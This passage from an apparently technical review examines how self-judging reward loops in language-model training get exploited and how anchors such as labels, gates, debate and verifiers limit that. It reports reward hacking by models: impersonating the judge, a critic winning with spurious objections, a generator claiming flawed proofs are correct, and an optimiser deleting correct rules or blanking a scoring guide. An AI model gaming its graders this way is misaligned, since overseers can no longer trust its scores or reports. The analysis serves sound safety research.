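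An averaged or older copy of the judge cannot serve as the independent grader that Chen and colleagues call for, because it shares most of the judge's errors.

The table sorts the stabilisers by how well they transfer to language models.

| GAN stabiliser | Language-model counterpart | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | Slowly updated teacher | Yes, with evidence from Zhang and colleagues; it delays new errors |
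| Pressure towards variety | Bonus for rare answers | Yes, with evidence from Hwang and Hwang, but at a cost in accuracy |
| Replay buffer | Old answers in the judge's training batches | Only with an opposing judge; RARO oscillated without it |
| Scoring relative to a real sample | Judge compares the answer with an expert's, as in RARO | Only with an opposing judge |
| Limits on the judge's pace | Accuracy thresholds in RAL and VARL | Only with an opposing judge; no separate test |
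| Bounded generator reward | Judge's probability as the reward, as in VARL | Only with an opposing judge; supported by theory, no separate test |
| Minibatch discrimination | Judge that compares batches of generated and human text | Untested |
| Weight decay on the judge | The same penalty | Untested as a remedy for oscillation |
| Gradient penalty | None that limits differences in score between whole texts | Blocked, because text is discrete |

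## Tying the reward to something outside the model

Most GAN stabilisers need a judge that can compare the generator's outputs with something real. The real-data term of the GAN objective, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]$, makes that comparison possible. If one deletes this term and leaves the two networks opposed, the judge trains only to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

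If a GAN's discriminator, D, were trained only on the generator's outputs, its objective would be highest when D is 0 for all of them. The best judge would then reject every output, good or bad, and the generator would learn nothing from it. A self-judging loop with an added opponent therefore also needs something that rewards the judge for accepting good outputs, and the generator must not be able to influence which outputs count as good.

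People can provide this outside information to a language model by labeling answers as right or wrong, or by writing examples for the model to match, as in RARO, VARL and RAL. A program can provide it by running code or checking a calculation. Where neither is possible, a separate judge can at least receive objections from an opponent before it decides.

### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

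In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how few labels a self-judging loop needs. In their method, RLME, the model solves a problem from GSM8K, then reads the problem, its solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "Yes". A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. Training compares the rewards of six solutions to each problem, much as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by their standard deviation.

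With this reward, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 30% to over 90%. Training on the correct answers produced almost the same curve, and the result held across six runs. The scoring program counted an answer only if the model put it in a box, so some of the rise may come from the model learning to do that, which both rewards would teach.

Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer over and over, or described it as the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question.

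In a shorter comparison, using a live judge or a frozen copy of the starting model made little difference. This fits Zhou's finding that changes in the answers can explain most of the exploitation even if the judge stays the same. Freezing a judge doesn't protect it from exploitation. With frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 models as judges, accuracy peaked and began to fall within the same short run.

Averaging the scores of four judges did not prevent the collapse. The reward was the average log-probability of "Yes" across the live model and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models, so one low probability could reduce it sharply. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the reward is −1.23, the same as if all four had put it at 0.29. The generator still produced wording that most of the judges accepted.

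### Why 1% of the answers was nearly enough

The remedy was to show the judge the correct answer for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable in the long run with answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with answers for 1%, or about 75 of the about 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The size of the rewards offers another explanation. The generator can't tell which problems come with an answer, so it can't limit an exploit to the others. Let g be what the exploit gains over an honest solution when the judge lacks the answer, and c what it loses when the judge has the answer. If a share q of the problems come with answers, the exploit loses on average when

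$$q\,c > (1-q)\,g, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \frac{g}{g+c}$$

Suppose the exploit raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.99 when the judge lacks the answer. When the judge has it, suppose a right answer gets 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, so c is 6.9. The share of problems that need answers then depends on how well honest solutions already score:

| Probability of "Yes" for an honest solution, without the answer | Share of problems that need answers |
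|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 3% |
| 0.50 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 19% |

A model that solves 90% of GSM8K problems probably earns high scores without cheating, so it would gain little from an exploit, and a 1% share is enough to deter it. On harder problems, the required share would be larger than the table suggests, because honest attempts would often be wrong too, and the judge would reject them along with the exploit.

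The 1% figure also depends on the logarithm and on not dividing by each group's standard deviation. A confident rejection lowers the reward by 6.9 points, more than 160 times what the exploit gains in the first row. If training divided by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, that large loss would count no more than a small gain elsewhere, and about half the problems would need answers. The 1% figure comes from one easy dataset, one model and one form of reward, so it isn't a general rule.

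Labels also constrain only what they measure. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the generator's prompt during training and a random answer there during testing. The model trained on correct-answer labels and the model that judged itself with the usual question both learned to justify whatever answer was in the prompt. A third model judged whether its solution led logically from the question to an answer, even an incorrect one. It was right over 80% of the time despite the misleading prompts.

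Mixing the two kinds of reward can lower accuracy on some tasks. On eight reading-comprehension datasets, training on correct answers alone gave an average accuracy of 62.1%. Adding a self-judged reward for answers that the text supports lowered this average to 57.0%, but raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval, a test whose texts contradict common knowledge. Most of the loss came from DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. Questions in DROP often require counting or arithmetic, so the right answer may not appear in the text, and a judge that checks the text for support could easily reject it.

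### Checking the tasks or checking the answers

When a model also writes its own problems, developers can apply an outside check to the problems before training or to the answers afterwards. Pu and colleagues compared the two. Their check on the problems, which they call a gate, runs each proposed program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. They rewarded the solver either for matching the program's true output or for agreement among its own predictions.

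Pu and colleagues set the proposer's reward to the solver's failure rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. They ran the experiment in Python and in a simple language of 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward uses | Python | Simple language |
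|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14 | 53 |
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67 | 63 |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | True output | Its own claim | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays decimals, so the solver learned nothing useful even when its reward was based on the true output. Once the gate was added, a solver trained without true outputs did almost as well as one trained with them. For this to work from a starting accuracy of 14%, the right output must usually have been more common than any single wrong one.

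Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The results in the simple language don't fully support the second claim. Without the gate, a solver trained on true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy, while one trained on agreement got much worse. When every problem has a definite answer, grounding the reward can prevent collapse by itself.

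The first half also has limits. The gate is a program, so the loop receives outside information even if the solver's reward does not use it directly. He and colleagues found that training with majority voting collapsed on the DAPO mathematics problems, which already have definite answers. The most stable of those runs lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing, while Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700, so the gated runs might also have declined later.

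A small leak in the gate did limited harm. When the gate let in 5% of the failing programs, the gap between the agreement reward and the solver's true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 on the training problems. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%, and was still 65.1% with a 20% leak. With a 40% leak, it fell to 0.4%. An average that included other kinds of programming tasks was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

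Opening the gate later was no safer. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept it strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict throughout. A run with the same leak from the start had 66.8% accuracy, and the large gap between the two leaky runs suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

Giving only the proposer access to the truth may make matters worse. In Python without the gate, a solver trained on agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, and suggest that clean, well-structured programs make it easier for the solver's predictions to converge on the same wrong output. The paradox rests on a comparison of two runs. But in the simple language, the solver with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy, 38% against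 18%.

Late in training, the strict gate admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs to the pool of training problems, and the solver stopped improving once it had reused the old ones. Raising the leak rate did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside instead.

### Rules that the model can apply itself

Sometimes a model can check its own answer by following a rule. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a type of number puzzle also used to test RARO, where checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Two small Qwen3 base models wrote solutions to 4,000 problems and judged their own solutions right or wrong. Those judgments were the reward.

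Both models did much better than they did when rewarded for confidence. The share of correct verdicts fell around step 200, as the generator began to exploit the judge, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. True accuracy rose throughout.

As in RAL, a judge that is wrong nearly half the time can still provide a useful training signal. Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Only 57.5% of its verdicts are correct, but right answers still receive 0.15 more reward on average. Pu and colleagues cite a proof that, for a fixed set of problems, learning reverses only when this difference becomes negative.

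He et al. interpret the recovery as resistance to exploitation. Another explanation is possible, because a judge that approves everything also becomes more accurate as the generator improves. The rise in true accuracy is better evidence, since it means the judge must have favoured right answers.

The result also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two versions. A model of the same size that had already learned to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

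He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but only the rule comes from outside. The model makes every judgment itself, so the reward is only as reliable as the model's ability to apply the rule. In this respect Countdown resembles the Sudoku puzzles of Song and colleagues, not their trivia questions.

### An opponent for the generator

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for cases where nobody has the answers and no program can check them. The team at Google DeepMind trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles. A generator solves a mathematics problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, its reward is 0.75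 and the critic's is 0.25.

Debate gives models opposing objectives, as a GAN does, but has no real data to compare their outputs against. The critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, so without an independent judge it would learn to object to everything. The judge has no access to the correct answers either, so it can only decide whether an objection makes sense, which may be easier than finding the error itself.

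Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Training with the judge alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6%, debate reached 74.7%, and training on correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and correct answers, a gain of only two points.

The larger benefit of debate was that accuracy stayed near its peak. With the judge alone, the generator learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, its verdicts became less accurate, and the generator's accuracy fell. Under debate, the impersonation did not appear, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. A developer without labels can't tell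 when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that peaks briefly.

These results required limiting the critic's visible text, and limits of up to 150 words worked. Without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Even with one, it used bold type and capital letters, quibbled over the wording of problems and eventually stopped conceding that a solution was right. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the limit may also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors. They are less concerned about the critic's dishonesty, because developers would keep only the generator's first answer after training.

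The critic also had to learn, since training with a critic whose weights were frozen worked no better than training without one. Debates that allowed a draw did no better either. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was easier to exploit, but letting the generator answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debates with the normal judge.

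One test for cycling paired generators with critics from slightly earlier or later in training and showed no clear sign of it. The paired versions were at most 5% of the training run apart, so the test could not reveal a return to a much older strategy.

Kenton and colleagues cite less favourable evidence on debate from a concurrent study, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They note that the study's starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the researchers restricted its reasoning to weaken it. The two studies also used different models and problems, so it is unclear why their results differ.

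### How large systems combine judges and checks

Developers of large models mix self-judgement with outside checks. For example, Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with a "self-judging mechanism", in which the model acts as its own critic on reports and other work that programs can't check. The critic first learns from preference data, then compares the model's answers in pairs against written criteria. Some of these criteria come from human annotators, and others are meant to keep the model from exploiting the reward.

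During reinforcement learning, the model also solves problems with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and programming, and the results continually update the critic. Moonshot hopes that learning from these tasks will also make the critic better at judging essays. But if an essay exploits a weakness in the critic that never matters in checkable tasks, those tasks won't expose it.

The URPO experiments give some reason for doubt, because the judge improved only slightly when training included checkable problems but no human-labelled rankings. Kimi K2's critic starts with preference data and learns directly from checked answers, advantages that URPO's model lacked in that test. Still, the result suggests that skill at solving checkable problems does not by itself make a model a good judge of open-ended answers.

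*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with much more direct human judgement. The task was to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, so checking the final answer was not enough. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors and 0 to those with fatal flaws. A verifier learned to predict these scores, with a reward of one minus its error.

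The verifier could still earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it described. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, without making the proof scores less accurate.

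The proof generator then trained on the verifier's scores. When Shao and colleagues asked it to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They made honest assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the generator's analysis. The table assumes that m is 1.

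| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that fails to prove the theorem earns more reward by reporting the failure than by claiming success, unless the verifier misses the flaw in the proof. In that case, the false claim earns the full reward.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. In the last two rounds, a program replaced human scoring. It ran many independent analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof got a 1. The program discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

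Repeating the analysis compensates for random oversights but not for shared ones. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will detect it 99.9% of the time. If the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept the flaw. Only occasional expert checks in this process could reveal such an error.

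Mathematicians assessed the finished system's best competition proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It searched extensively for these proofs, and a proof had to pass 64 checks by the same model to get a perfect internal score. The results are strong evidence that a self-checking model can find correct proofs after expert-guided training, but they don't show how long training could continue without new expert labels.

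The later model in *DeepSeek-V4* also still relies on some human annotations to judge its own outputs.

### When the anchor is wrong or missing

Outside information can also be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems in which one language model rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. No weights changed, but the search exploited errors much as training does. When faulty software reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to make the output match the reversed labels.

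In another case, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, so the surrounding program recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. That score happened to be closer to the average human rating, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program accepted the broken instructions as an improvement.

Wahi's main remedy is to have a failed mechanical check always override a language model's approval. VARL likewise gives zero reward to an output that fails its check. Random mistakes in the labels are less dangerous than consistent ones. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on fixed problems kept most of its benefit even though the checker was wrong up to 15% of the time.

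No program can make the final check on essays, advice or open-ended research. Lists of specific requirements are a common substitute, but a model can meet them and still write worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare answers from before and after training on such lists, once with the list and once without it. Among the 432 pairs where the judges had a clear preference both times, those with the list preferred the trained model's answer in 373. In 304 of those 373, judges without the list preferred the original model's answer.

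Debate does not yet fill this gap, because Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics with known answers. They expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no definite answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, to evaluate debates on such questions. That model could share the trained model's mistakes, as the judges in Zhou's experiments did, so people would still need to check some of its judgments.
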